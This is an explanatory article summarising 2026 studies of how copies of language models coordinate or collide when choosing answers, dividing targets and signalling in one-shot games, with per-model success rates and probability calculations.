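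Two calls to DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer 11 per cent of the time, while two calls to Gemma 3 27B did so 93 per cent of the time. Pairing different models cut the average match rate to 9 per cent. Raising the temperature also reduced matching, as did telling a model to write a long list of answers and choose one at random. But a higher temperature made models worse at a second task that rewarded giving the same answer. Models matched 72 per cent of the time on that task, compared with 31 per cent for people.

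Independent copies of a model can make the same choice even when their sampling has no skew. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proves that copies drawing from the same distribution are most likely to all choose differently when that distribution is even. For two copies and eight targets, their chance of choosing differently is then 7/8. In the paper's test, two copies of a Qwen3.5 model had to collect eight balls within ten steps, and a ball counted only if exactly one copy picked it. The copies could see which balls remained but not each other's current pick. Their chance of finishing in the minimum of four steps is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27 per cent.

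The limit is less severe over ten steps, because the copies can recover from collisions. Two copies choosing evenly at random among the remaining balls would finish within the ten steps about 98 per cent of the time, but the models did far worse. At temperature zero they never finished, even when the prompts called one copy Leader and the other Follower, because after each collision both moved to the same new ball. At temperature 0.7, with these labels and a standard reasoning prompt, they finished 40.7 per cent of the time across this task and two similar ones. Prompting each copy to predict the other's choice before making its own raised this to 72.7 per cent, although only about 30 per cent of the predictions were right.

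Yuan and colleagues prompted each copy to work out how the team should divide the targets and then take the share that went with its label. The copies finished 99.3 per cent of the time, only slightly better than uniform random draws would do. But the method also works when both copies have to pick the same one of eight balls. The labelled copies succeeded every time, whereas random picks would match one time in eight.

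Labels may also explain a result in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked two copies of a model to state probabilities for their actions in a one-shot game, then calculated the expected payoff from those probabilities, so the result didn't depend on whether the models could choose actions at those rates. In games that rewarded choosing differently, several small open-weight models scored below −0.5 on a scale where −1 is the worst outcome, 0 is an equilibrium and 1 is the best outcome. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. Two copies with the same probabilities could not score that high, because in a game with two actions they would choose differently at most half the time. The copies must have used a difference between their prompts, most likely that one was Player 1 and the other Player 2.

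Telling a model that its partner is an identical copy is less useful. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a game where one copy sees a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which. The first copy can remove a wall so that the second sees the animal, which earns the pair 5. It can instead send a free signal with a light, which earns 10 if the second copy guesses correctly and loses 10 if it guesses wrong. The signal works only if both copies agree on what the light means, and nothing in the game determines that.

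If a model takes "light on" to mean "cat" with frequency q in both roles, two fresh calls agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Signalling beats removing the wall only if they agree more than 75 per cent of the time, which requires q above about 85 per cent or below about 15 per cent. A strong enough skew would therefore help here, although it ruins a patrol. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean "cat" and coordinated well with itself.

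Other models acted as if they had such a convention when they did not. When the prompt revealed that its partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5 per cent of the time, down from about 75 per cent. Instead it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, which gave its partner no information. More reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2 did, so newer models are not consistently better.
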